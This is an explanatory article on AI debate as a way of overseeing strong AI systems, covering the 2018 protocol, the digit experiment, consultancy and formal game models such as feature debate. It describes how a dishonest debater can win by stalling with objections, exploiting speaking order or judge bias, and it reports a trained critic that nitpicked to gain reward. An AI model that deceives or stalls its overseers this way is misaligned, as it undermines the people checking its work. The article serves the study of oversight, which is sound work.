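# AI debate as a game: formal models of the protocol and the choice of what to reward

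## What AI debate is and what it is for

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on work that is too complex for a person to check directly. Two systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, usually a human, who decides which one wins. The winner earns a reward, and training on these rewards shapes what both systems say. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Theorists have since modeled it as a mathematical game, with players, moves and payoffs, and studied which rules make telling the truth the best strategy.

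### The supervision problem

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of supervising AI with an agent that has finished a quantitative social science project and submits a long paper with its code. The agent made many decisions that had several plausible options. It also had to follow rules that weren't in the task description, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up whichever looked most surprising. A reader of the paper may see no sign of these decisions or of a broken rule. Yet someone has to grade the work, because the agent will learn from the grade.

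Other errors are hard to see for more ordinary reasons. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studied nine AI research agents and found that most of the unsupported numbers in their papers were real values from their own files, attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only searches the files for each number would therefore pass almost all of them.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level researchers to check claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. Checking a single claim can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds. The claims included some hidden test items with known answers. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. About four in five of the test claims were false, so a good part of the specialists' mistakes came from accepting false claims.

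Software teams have a similar problem. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company as AI tools came to write most of its code. Each reviewer's load doubled, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, so the reduced scrutiny had caused no visible damage by the end of the study.

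When a system is in training, a missed error can also affect its later work. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and the model is adjusted towards whatever they rate highly. If the raters reliably miss some kind of error, training does not discourage it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the remaining errors will therefore be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI systems, with help from AI, on tasks that the supervisor cannot check directly.

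### The protocol of 2018

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by asking what to do when human judgement runs out. For easy tasks a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. For somewhat harder ones a person can't perform the task but recognises a good result, and ratings are enough. Beyond that point a result may have a flaw too subtle for the rater, so a second system could point the flaw out. But the alleged flaw may be bogus, which means the first system needs a chance to reply, and so on. The protocol cuts this regress down to five steps:

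1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

Training would work by self-play, the method AlphaZero used to learn Go. A system plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace. Since human time is expensive, a second model could learn to predict the judge's verdicts and judge most of the training debates. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer without a debate.

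The example in the 2018 paper is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and sure of Alaska after Alice's objection, so the debate should run until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments instead of covering all the merits of Alaska and Bali, and the hope is that two strong opponents will choose a path that is informative about the whole tree. A debater who abandons that path loses. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she has conceded that Bali is better than Alaska.

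*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a use of debate on a codebase, where one debater writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one call to a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation. The judge then only has to check which version the production system runs.

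The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a hypothesis to be tested empirically in each setting. They prove that when the judge is an idealised algorithm, optimal play can settle questions far beyond what the judge could answer alone, but human judges have flaws that such an algorithm lacks, such as a tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on the judge as much as on the debaters. A lie will succeed if refuting it takes longer than the debate allows, or if the judge cannot follow the refutation.

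The second half of the experiment by Huang and colleagues gives some indirect support to the idea that people are better at settling a well-documented dispute than at checking a claim from scratch. The same specialists reviewed their verdicts in three rounds, each time ruling on objections that AI agents had backed with evidence, and their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. In the first round, a correct agent led the specialist to correct a wrong verdict on 22.4% of the claims, while a mistaken agent led the specialist to abandon a right one on 2.8%. But nobody had trained these agents to win arguments, so the results don't address the worry about what such training would do in debate.

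### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier trained to name a digit from six random non-black pixels. By itself, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, both players saw the full image. Each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had six. The judge then picked the digit it found more likely of the two. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

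OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that demonstrate a lie.

These figures are mostly of historical interest now, and comparing them takes some care because the unaided judge chose among ten digits, while the judge in the debate chose between two. The liar did get credit, though, if any of the nine wrong digits would have worked. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong among all ten. The honest player won 74.4% of those games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This is a closer comparison with the unaided judge, and it shows a considerably smaller gain. In the four-pixel games of this version, the honest player won 68.4% of the time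 when moving second and only 51.0% when moving first.

The debaters in this experiment also did not learn. Irving and colleagues assigned the honest and lying roles and chose the moves with a tree search that had full access to the judge. So the result bears on whether the truth has an advantage under strong play, in a setting where debaters cannot fake the evidence. It does not test whether training would lead debaters to pick the honest side.

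### Consultancy, the one-sided alternative

A judge might do just as well by listening to a single capable system. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, called this arrangement consultancy and used it as the baseline for debate. One expert argues for one of two answers, and the judge asks questions and then decides. In their version, the consultant must defend a randomly chosen answer, which is false half the time. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, where a non-expert also faces a single expert of uncertain reliability. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy.

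The random assignment makes a large difference to any comparison with debate. Under random assignment, a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time, however able the consultant is. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks is correct. If it is right 90% of the time, the same judge will be too. The same debate could therefore beat one baseline and lose to the other. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer the open version because it lacks a critic but doesn't force anyone to defend a falsehood.

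*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that judges in open consultancy found the consultant equally convincing whether or not it had picked the correct answer. Such a judge adopts the consultant's mistakes, and debate adds an opponent to expose them.

Another protocol, double consultancy, gives the judge a separate case for each answer, but neither side replies to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares judge accuracy under double consultancy and debate to measure how much refutation contributes.

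### The game theory that debate needs

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, which for a debater covers the opening answer and the reply to every possible objection.

In a simplified version of the social-science paper debate, each side makes one choice. Alice submits either an honest paper or one with a false result that depends on a flaw in the data or in the code. Bob has time to examine the data or the code, but not both. He wins if he finds a flaw, and otherwise Alice wins. The table gives Alice's payoff, and Bob's is its negative.

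| Alice's strategy | Bob examines the data | Bob examines the code |
|---|---|---|
| Honest paper | 1 | 1 |
| False result, flaw in the data | −1 | 1 |
| False result, flaw in the code | 1 | −1 |

Alice's payoff when she plays a and Bob plays b is u_A(a, b), and Bob's is u_B(a, b). In every cell u_A + u_B = 0, so the game is zero-sum and one player's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues chose a zero-sum game deliberately. They considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but the judge has no independent definition of honesty, and two debaters with a common interest could settle on the same plausible falsehood.

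A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. Honesty is dominant for Alice because the first row's entry is at least as high as any other in both columns. Bob has no dominant strategy, since the right place to look depends on where the flaw is. If he had time to examine both the data and the code, examining both would be dominant.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The pair (a*, b*) is a Nash equilibrium if u_A(a*, b*) ≥ u_A(a, b*) for every a, and u_B(a*, b*) ≥ u_B(a*, b) for every b. An honest paper with either of Bob's checks is an equilibrium, because Alice already has the highest payoff and Bob loses whichever check he runs. A false result is never part of an equilibrium, because Bob gains by switching if he is checking the wrong place, and Alice gains by moving the flaw or being honest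 if he is checking the right one. Letting the players choose at random doesn't change this.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first. The follower sees the commitment and plays the best reply, and the leader chooses with that reply in mind. If Alice leads, every lie loses because Bob knows which flaw she has committed to, so her best commitment is honesty. If Bob leads and commits to examining the data, Alice can win with either a flaw in the code or an honest paper, and the payoffs give her no reason to prefer honesty. If Bob instead commits to tossing a coin to decide whether to check the data or the code, honesty is her best reply, because it still earns her 1 while either lie earns her 0 on average.

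In a real debate nobody tells Bob where the flaw is, so it matters a lot which of these concepts a proof relies on. Li and colleagues give Bob a fixed procedure that defeats any dishonest Alice with overwhelming probability. In the earlier protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob has a winning reply to each dishonest Alice, but the reply depends on her strategy. Li and colleagues expect the dominant-strategy version to be much more stable to train. This is plausible, but their theorems are about the game, not training.

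### What a formal model has to settle

The 2018 description leaves many details open, and anyone who wants to prove something about debate has to specify them. One such detail is what each participant knows and can compute. The complexity argument of Irving and colleagues gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Later models limit that power, so a debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

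The modeller also has to specify what the debaters may say, whether they must commit to an answer beforehand, and what the judge can check. Debaters might reveal true pixels from an image or write free text that may be false. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge could not read the story in dispute but could rely on short certified quotations from it. Theorists usually model the human judge as a black box that answers small yes-or-no questions.

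Small changes to the payoffs change the kind of game. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The two scores add up to −2 when the judge ends at 50–50 and to about −3.5 when the judge ends at 90–10. Because the total varies, the game was not zero-sum. The scores also depended only on the judge's final belief. A modeller could reward correct answers instead, if some source of correct answers were available.

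A theorem's scope also depends on its solution concept. A theorem that honesty is dominant holds against any opponent. A theorem about Nash equilibria applies only when neither debater can do better by changing their own strategy alone. A theorem about Stackelberg equilibria assumes that the leader keeps a fixed strategy and the follower has had the chance to adapt to it.

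## A debate written as a game, and when optimal play gives true answers

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, combined all these details in a single model and asked for which questions the best possible debaters would give true answers. The general model is so flexible that little follows from it directly, so most of their results come from a simplified version called feature debate, which is small enough to solve by hand.

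### The environment and the rules

Some parts of a debate are outside the designer's control. Kovařík and Carey call them the environment, and it has six components:

- a set of possible worlds, meaning ways that things might be
- a prior distribution π over the worlds, from which chance draws the actual one
- a set of questions
- a set of answers
- a function τ that measures how far an answer is from the truth in a given world
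- a set of experiments the judge could run, each of which narrows down which world is the actual one

If the question is which restaurant to visit, τ could be how dissatisfied the diner would be at each one, and an experiment might compare two menus. For questions with a clear right answer, τ can be 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one.

The designer chooses the question and the permitted answers, the language of the arguments, which arguments are legal at each point, when the debate stops, how to pick the judge's experiment, and the payoffs. A computer can enforce some of these rules, such as a ban on repeating the same string. Others need a person to enforce them, such as a ban on rephrasing an old point. Kovařík and Carey treat the judge as part of the rules rather than as a player, so the judge has no goals or strategy.

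Play then has seven steps:

1. Chance draws a world, and both debaters see it along with the question.
2. The debaters choose their answers, a1 and a2, at the same time.
3. They take turns making arguments until the stopping rule ends the exchange.
4. The judge runs one experiment, whose choice may depend on what the debaters said.
5. Each debater receives a payoff between −1 and 1 that depends on the exchange and the result of the experiment. The two payoffs add up to zero.
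6. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome. A coin toss settles ties.
7. The debate error is the distance τ between the outcome and the truth.

The true answer plays no part until step 7, after the game is over. The payoffs at step 5 can't depend on it, because the judge doesn't know it. So whether honesty is rewarded depends on whether the exchange and the one experiment happen to favour the true answer.

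### Two phases, and a standard of success

After Alice and Bob give their answers, the rest of the debate is a zero-sum game in which both players see every move, like chess. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game gives the first player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. Alice and Bob can work out this value for any pair of answers before the argument starts. The choice of answers then reduces to a table of payoffs, like the one for the social-science paper, with a row for each answer Alice might give and a column for each of Bob's. If a coin toss decides who argues first and the rules treat both sides alike, exchanging the two answers only changes the sign of the payoff, so neither debater starts with an advantage.

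Kovařík and Carey measure a debate design by the error that remains under optimal play. A debate is ε-truth-promoting in a world if every outcome that can occur in that world under any Nash equilibrium has an error of at most ε. It is ε-truth-promoting if this holds in every world the prior allows. A weaker standard, ε-truth-promoting in expectation, requires only that in every Nash equilibrium the error averages at most ε over the worlds and any randomness in the debaters' play. When ε is 0, they call the debate truth-promoting.

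Later theorists mostly use a different standard. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) fixes one probability above a half and another below it. Completeness requires the honest defender of a true claim to win with at least the higher probability against every opponent. Soundness requires that no defender of a false claim win with more than the lower probability against the honest challenger. These conditions guarantee how a specified honest strategy fares against any opponent, while truth promotion concerns what happens when both sides play optimally. The success criterion for the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is closer to truth promotion in expectation, because it requires every equilibrium to lead the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly.

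### Feature debate

The MNIST experiment of Irving and colleagues, in which debaters reveal pixels, inspired the simplified model. A world is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, which Kovařík and Carey call features. The question is about the value of some function f of these features, also between 0 and 1. A yes/no question is the special case in which f is always 0 or 1. The error of an answer a in world w is the distance |f(w) − a|. A debater makes an argument by revealing one feature, and each debater has N turns.

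Alice gains nothing by misreporting a feature, because Bob can point to the lie and the judge can use the single experiment to check it. Kovařík and Carey therefore leave lies out of the analysis. Without this check, debate may not help the judge. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models competing debaters whose statements carry no penalty and don't commit them to anything. It proves that, in the worst equilibrium, the judge's chance of error is exactly what it was before the debate. Debate can't increase that chance, because the judge can always ignore the debaters. But there is also an equilibrium in which their messages carry no information, which economists call a babbling equilibrium, so an improvement isn't guaranteed.

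The judge in feature debate starts from the correct prior. After each revealed feature, the judge averages f over the worlds that are still possible, weighted by their probability. The average after all 2N arguments is f̂. The judge naively treats the features as if they had been revealed by chance, ignoring that the debaters picked them.

Alice's payoff is

u1 = |f̂ − a2| − |f̂ − a1|

and Bob's is the negative of this. A debater gains by being close to the judge's final belief and by having an opponent who is far from it.

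Suppose Alice gave the higher answer. Her payoff never falls when f̂ rises, so she reveals whatever pushes the belief up, and Bob reveals whatever pushes it down. Under optimal play the belief can end in only two places, depending on who starts:

f̂↑↓ = max min … max min f̂ (the debater pushing up starts)

f̂↓↑ = min max … min max f̂ (the debater pushing down starts)

Each max or min is a choice of which feature to reveal next. The first value is never greater than the second, because moving second is never a disadvantage here.

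The central lemma of Kovařík and Carey is that the optimal answers are exactly those in the interval from f̂↑↓ to f̂↓↑. Averaged over the two orders of argument, Alice's expected payoff is the distance of Bob's answer from this interval minus the distance of her own. Their proof has an extra factor of one half, which doesn't change the conclusion. Suppose the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7, Alice answers 0.5 and Bob answers 0.9. If Bob argues second, the belief ends at 0.7 and Alice's payoff is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. If he argues first, it ends at 0.3 and her payoff is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Her average is 0.2, which is the distance of Bob's answer from the interval.

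So any answer inside the interval is dominant in the answering phase. These answers all earn the same payoff, so a debater has no incentive to choose the true answer over the others when it lies inside the interval, and is penalised for giving it when it lies outside. The worst error under optimal play is the distance from the truth to the farther end of the interval.

### Three yes/no features

Suppose the question is whether three yes/no features of a world are all 1, where 1 means yes. The world also has many features that are irrelevant to the question. All three relevant features are 1, so the true answer is also 1. The judge's prior treats every feature as a fair coin toss, so the judge initially gives "yes" a probability of 1/8.

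With one turn each, the debater who gave the higher answer reveals one of the three relevant features, and the judge's belief rises to 1/4. None of the three is zero, so the other debater has nothing damaging to show and reveals an irrelevant feature, which leaves the belief at 1/4. The order of play makes no difference, so the interval shrinks to the single point 1/4, which is the only optimal answer. The belief ends at 1/2 with two turns each and at 1 with three.

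Alice and Bob both know that the answer is yes. But if Alice answers 1 (yes) in the one-turn debate and Bob answers 1/4, her payoff is |1/4 − 1/4| − |1/4 − 1| = −3/4. Both will therefore answer 1/4, for an error of 3/4. The error is 1/2 with two turns each and disappears with three. These errors occur even though the judge's prior is correct and the debaters know everything and can't lie.

The example also shows that the two standards of success can give very different results. In the other seven combinations of the three features, at least one feature is 0, and revealing it settles the answer in one turn with an error of 0. The average error of the one-turn debate is therefore only 3/32, or about 0.09. With ten features instead of three, the average drops to about 0.001, while the error when the answer is yes rises to 0.998. Judged by average error alone, this debate would look almost perfect,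 even though it fails whenever the answer is yes.

More generally, a feature debate with N turns each is truth-promoting whenever the question depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant alone. Kovařík and Carey show that with N + 1 relevant features, the error can be 1 in the worst world and, for a different question, 1/2 on average. The worst-case question lets features take any value between 0 and 1 and asks whether N + 1 of them are all exactly 1. The judge's prior probability of this is zero, so the judge's belief stays at 0 until the debaters have revealed all N + 1.

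### Unfair, unstable and distracting questions

The three-feature question is what Kovařík and Carey call an unfair question. It is a logical AND, so the answer is yes only if all K features are 1. The honest debater has to reveal all K, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. Someone defending the claim that all forty tables in a paper are correct is in the same position if she can show the judge only one table at a time.

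For an unstable question, they replace AND with XOR, which is 1 if the number of ones among the K features is odd and 0 if it is even. With a fair-coin prior, the last hidden feature is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged, so the judge's belief stays at 1/2 until all K are revealed. A debater who wants to keep the full set from being revealed can reveal irrelevant features instead, so the only optimal answer is 1/2 unless one side can reveal all K alone. That answer is off by 1/2 in every world, so the average error equals the worst-case error.

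A small change to the prior makes the belief swing instead. Suppose there are five relevant features, all equal to 1, and the judge thinks each has only a 1% chance of being 1. At the start, the judge gives "odd" a probability of about 0.05. As the debaters reveal the features one by one, this probability changes to 0.96, 0.03, 0.98, 0.01 and finally 1. The judge is confident at every step but changes sides each time, because the judge always expects the remaining features to be 0. If the debate stops before all five are revealed, whoever spoke last wins.

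The third construction shows how a dishonest debater can stall. It multiplies a question f, whose true answer is 1, by a function S(x, y) of two further features. S is 0 if x = 1 and y ≠ 1, and it is 1 otherwise. We can read x = 1 as a problem with the answer and y = 1 as its fix. Under a uniform prior on the numbers between 0 and 1, the problem has probability zero, so multiplying by S leaves the judge's initial belief unchanged. But suppose x and y are both actually 1. When the dishonest debater reveals x, the judge's belief falls to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn revealing y to restore it.

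If the dishonest debater can raise d such problems and each takes k features to explain away, the honest debater could need d × k more turns than the original question required. The dishonest debater needs only one turn to raise each problem, so the judge runs out of patience before hearing all the explanations and goes with a surface impression.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a milder version that arose in training. Its critic, whose reward rose as the other model's fell, learned to nitpick the wording of problems, such as by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The tactic sometimes earned a fraction of the reward but rarely a majority verdict, because the judge worked through the solution and the objection step by step. That check doesn't protect the judge in Kovařík and Carey's construction,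 because the revealed problem really would invalidate the answer if the fix didn't exist.

### The advantage of the last word

A debater can make bolder moves when the opponent has no chance to reply. By the lemma, if both answers lie within the optimal interval, the debater who argues second gets a payoff of |a1 − a2|. In the swinging XOR debate, this can be close to the highest payoff in the game. Randomising the order is fair to Alice and Bob, but a coin toss then decides the outcome. If both know the order in advance, the second speaker does best by choosing at random between the two ends of the interval, and the first hedges with answers that average to the interval's midpoint.

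Kovařík and Carey suggest that designers use this advantage as a warning sign. If reversing the order of argument changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. Both ends of the interval are optimal answers. If the interval has width δ, the truth is at least δ/2 away from one of them, so the worst error is at least δ/2. It equals δ/2 only if the truth lies exactly in the middle.

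The test can reveal error but can't rule it out. In the three-feature example, the order makes no difference, but the error with one turn each is still 3/4. The fair-coin XOR question has no order effect either. Even where δ is large, a designer could miss it if the two debaters happen to give similar answers, because the second speaker's payoff is only as large as the gap between their answers.

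The effect was in the right direction in the digit experiment. When the liar named no digit in advance, the honest player gained 14 to 17 percentage points from moving second. When the liar had to commit to a digit, Irving and colleagues found a difference of only about 3 points, and the honest player won more often.

An order effect is harder to interpret when the judge reads text, because it may come from the judge's habits rather than from evidence left unsaid. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) notes that when debaters speak in turn, the second can rebut the first's final argument, but the first can't reply. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side that spoke last. In the four-team debates of *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 always picked one of the two teams that spoke later, usually the last.

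People may instead favour the first speaker. Kovařík and Carey mention in passing that anchoring and framing could give that speaker an edge, and a later study provides some evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The readers named the culprit correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 people who read a debate without deliberate rhetorical manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across them. Part of the gap may therefore be due to the culprit's accuser going first in the easier stories.

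### When the evidence is independent

Debate works much better on some kinds of question, such as those that involve weighing pros and cons, as when choosing a car. Kovařík and Carey model this kind with an unknown fact X, which is either true or false, and features that are statistically independent given X. The debaters argue about how likely X is, and the true answer is the probability of X given all the features. A debate can therefore reach the true answer and still leave the judge unsure whether X is true.

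The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. A belief with probability p has log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for a probability of one half, positive above it and negative below. When the evidence is independent, each revealed feature adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds:

log( P(feature | X true) / P(feature | X false) )

This amount is the argument's strength, and it doesn't depend on what else the debaters have said. Each debater should therefore reveal the strongest arguments for its own side, in any order, and the opponent can't weaken them.

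Suppose the judge starts at 50–50 on X. The arguments for X have strengths 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and those against it have strengths 1.5 and 0.2.

| Turns each | Total for X | Total against X | Log-odds | Judge's belief | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0 |

In the third round, the debater arguing against X has run out of evidence and shows something irrelevant. For each debate length, the only optimal answer is the belief in the table, and speaking last gives no advantage. After two turns each, most of the error is gone, although one argument is still missing.

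The error in the judge's log-odds is the difference between the total strengths of the arguments each side has not yet made. It shrinks quickly if both sides start with their strongest arguments and the rest add little, but independence alone doesn't ensure that. Suppose the case for X consists of one argument of strength 2.0, and the case against it consists of twenty arguments of strength 0.3. After one turn each, the judge believes X with probability 0.85. The side against X needs seven turns to outweigh the single argument for it. The correct probability, given all the arguments, is about 0.02. A short debate of this kind favours a side with a few strong arguments over one with many weak ones.

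If the debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can sometimes stop early. In the example from the table, say the two answers were 0.86 and 0.3, with a midpoint of 0.58. After two turns each, the log-odds stand at 1.3. The opposing debater's latest argument had a strength of 0.2, so the one remaining argument can't be stronger than that. The belief therefore can't fall below 0.75, which is above the midpoint, so the higher answer has already won. This wasn't clear after one turn each, because two more arguments of strength 1.5 would have reversed the result. The same reasoning bounds the error if the judge knows how many features are relevant, since no remaining feature can be stronger than the last one shown on its side.

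*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a similar judge, who adds up evidence in log-odds and ignores how the debaters selected it. Any number of debaters can take part, and each sees the earlier answers before giving their own. In every round, each debater supports their answer with one piece of evidence, and evidence for the truth is slightly stronger than evidence for a false answer. The debaters mainly want the judge to choose them, but all else equal they prefer the judge to be wrong. With two possible answers and enough rounds, the debaters in equilibrium all tell the truth if their number is even and all lie if it is odd.

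This happens because the judge effectively sides with the larger group of debaters. With an even number of debaters, the two groups can be the same size, and the truth then wins because its evidence is stronger. With an odd number, one group is always larger and wins regardless of its evidence, so the debaters' slight malice determines which group that is. If the evidence slightly favours the lie and the debaters are slightly benevolent, the result reverses, and two debaters both lie. In this model, the usual two-player debate therefore does well exactly when the evidence slightly favours the truth. The debaters' preferences are fixed in this game, whereas Kovařík and Carey let the designer choose the payoffs.

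### When each argument carries one bit

The other favourable case covers questions where knowing the features roughly is nearly as good as knowing them exactly. Each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature, and the debaters must reveal a feature's digits in order. From the first digit, the judge learns which half of the range from 0 to 1 the feature lies in, from the second which quarter, and so on.

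Kovařík and Carey assume that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its value can't differ between two worlds by more than a constant L times the distance between them. They measure this distance with weights that halve from each feature to the next: 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third. Later features can therefore change the answer only slightly. Under this assumption, they state that a debate with N turns each is ε-truth-promoting with

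ε = L / 2^⌊√N⌋

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down.

The proof needs only one debater who wants an accurate result. She reveals the features in sweeps, and in the kth sweep she gives one more digit of each of the first k features. After n sweeps, or n(n + 1)/2 turns, each of the first n features contributes 1/2^(n+1) to the remaining uncertainty and all the later ones together contribute 1/2^n, for a total of (n + 2)/2^(n+1). Any world still possible is within this distance of the real one, so the judge's average is off by at most L times that distance. The opponent can't prevent this, because anything he reveals only narrows the possibilities further.

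For short debates, this argument doesn't quite give the simple bound. With one turn each, for example, it gives 3L/4 rather than L/2. From 66 turns onwards, the exact expression is always below the simple bound. At 66 turns, the error is at most about 0.3% of L, even though the judge has seen only a few digits of the first eleven features and possibly nothing of the infinitely many others.

The assumption excludes the hard questions. In an AND of K yes/no features, changing the last one can flip the answer from 1 to 0, although its weight is only 1/2^K. L is therefore at least 2^K, and the bound isn't useful until N is around K², whereas revealing all the features takes only K turns. The theorem's practical value depends on how many real questions have reasons whose importance tails off as the assumption requires. Kovařík and Carey leave for future work how well their special cases match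 real debates.

### A judge who knows that the evidence is selected

Some of the failures of feature debate come from the judge's naivety. In the three-feature example, a judge who thought about Bob's motives could reach the right answer after one turn each. Bob is arguing for the lower answer, and a single 0 would have won him the debate. He showed something irrelevant instead, so there probably wasn't a 0 to show. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) traces this sceptical inference from silence to two economics papers of 1981, by Grossman and by Milgrom. According to the paper, the evidence shows that people are somewhat sceptical, but not sceptical enough. Real judges probably fall between the naive judge and the ideal one. The inference also assumes that Bob would have found a 0 if there had been one.

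The rule for picking a winner can also be designed to account for debaters choosing which evidence to present. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who hears two economists argue over whether raising the minimum wage helps or hurts productivity. One side can draw on 32 historical cases and the other on 8, but the politician has time to read only four from each. Both can supply four good cases, so a judge who only adds up the evidence cannot tell which side had more to choose from.

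The politician can still learn which side has more cases by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit. In one general method, the judge publishes a random ranking of all possible submissions, and whoever submits the higher-ranked one wins. If one economist has 32 cases, the other has 8, and each submits four, the first has 35,960 possible submissions and the second has 70, so the first wins about 99.8% of the time.

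This works because the judge knows the structure of the problem and can commit to a rule before the debate. The approach also assumes that the side with more arguments available is right, which would be wrong when twenty weak arguments face a single decisive one. Finding the best rule is hard in general. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether a flawless rule exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is efficient in every case.

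### High-level claims and commitments

The biggest omission in feature debate is general claims. Debaters can only point to single features, while real arguments consist mostly of claims about how multiple details fit together. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of debate and call adding them an especially promising way to extend their model. They also list other problems their model leaves out, including biased or bribable judges, collusion between debaters, and differences in debaters' skill.

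Irving and colleagues give the example of an argument over whether a photo shows a dog or a cat, where the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that the brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other says that it's a collar on a white cat. Each claim limits what its speaker can say later. A debater loses by contradicting their original answer or an earlier claim, or by making a claim so specific that the judge can check it and find it false. Irving and colleagues built a website where people could play this game, and in informal play they found it extremely difficult to lie, provided the players knew how to play. For example, a liar who denies that a green spot is the cat's eye has to say what it is instead. If the liar calls it a blade of grass, the green should continue above and below the spot.

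With such claims, the three-feature question takes one claim and one check, where feature debate needed three turns each. If Alice says "all three are 1", Bob has to name one that isn't, and the judge checks that one. For an XOR question, Alice can write down the running result after each feature. If her final result is wrong, she must have misreported a feature or made a mistake at some step, and Bob points to it. Stalling also fails, because Alice has already written down both the apparent problem and its fix.

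*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea, which it calls cross-examination, into a general theorem. Any yes/no function of yes/no inputs can be written as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice states the output of every gate. Bob either accepts or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and the three values at that gate, which takes log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. For an AND of 1,024 features, that is about 13 bits, whereas feature debate would have needed 1,024 turns from each side. An XOR of the same size takes a couple of bits more.

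So later work has added commitments, which in principle make it easy to answer the questions that feature debate failed on. Kovařík and Carey had suggested a different approach, in which debaters would make claims about the variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. They also warned that such networks are difficult to obtain and take a lot of computation to use.

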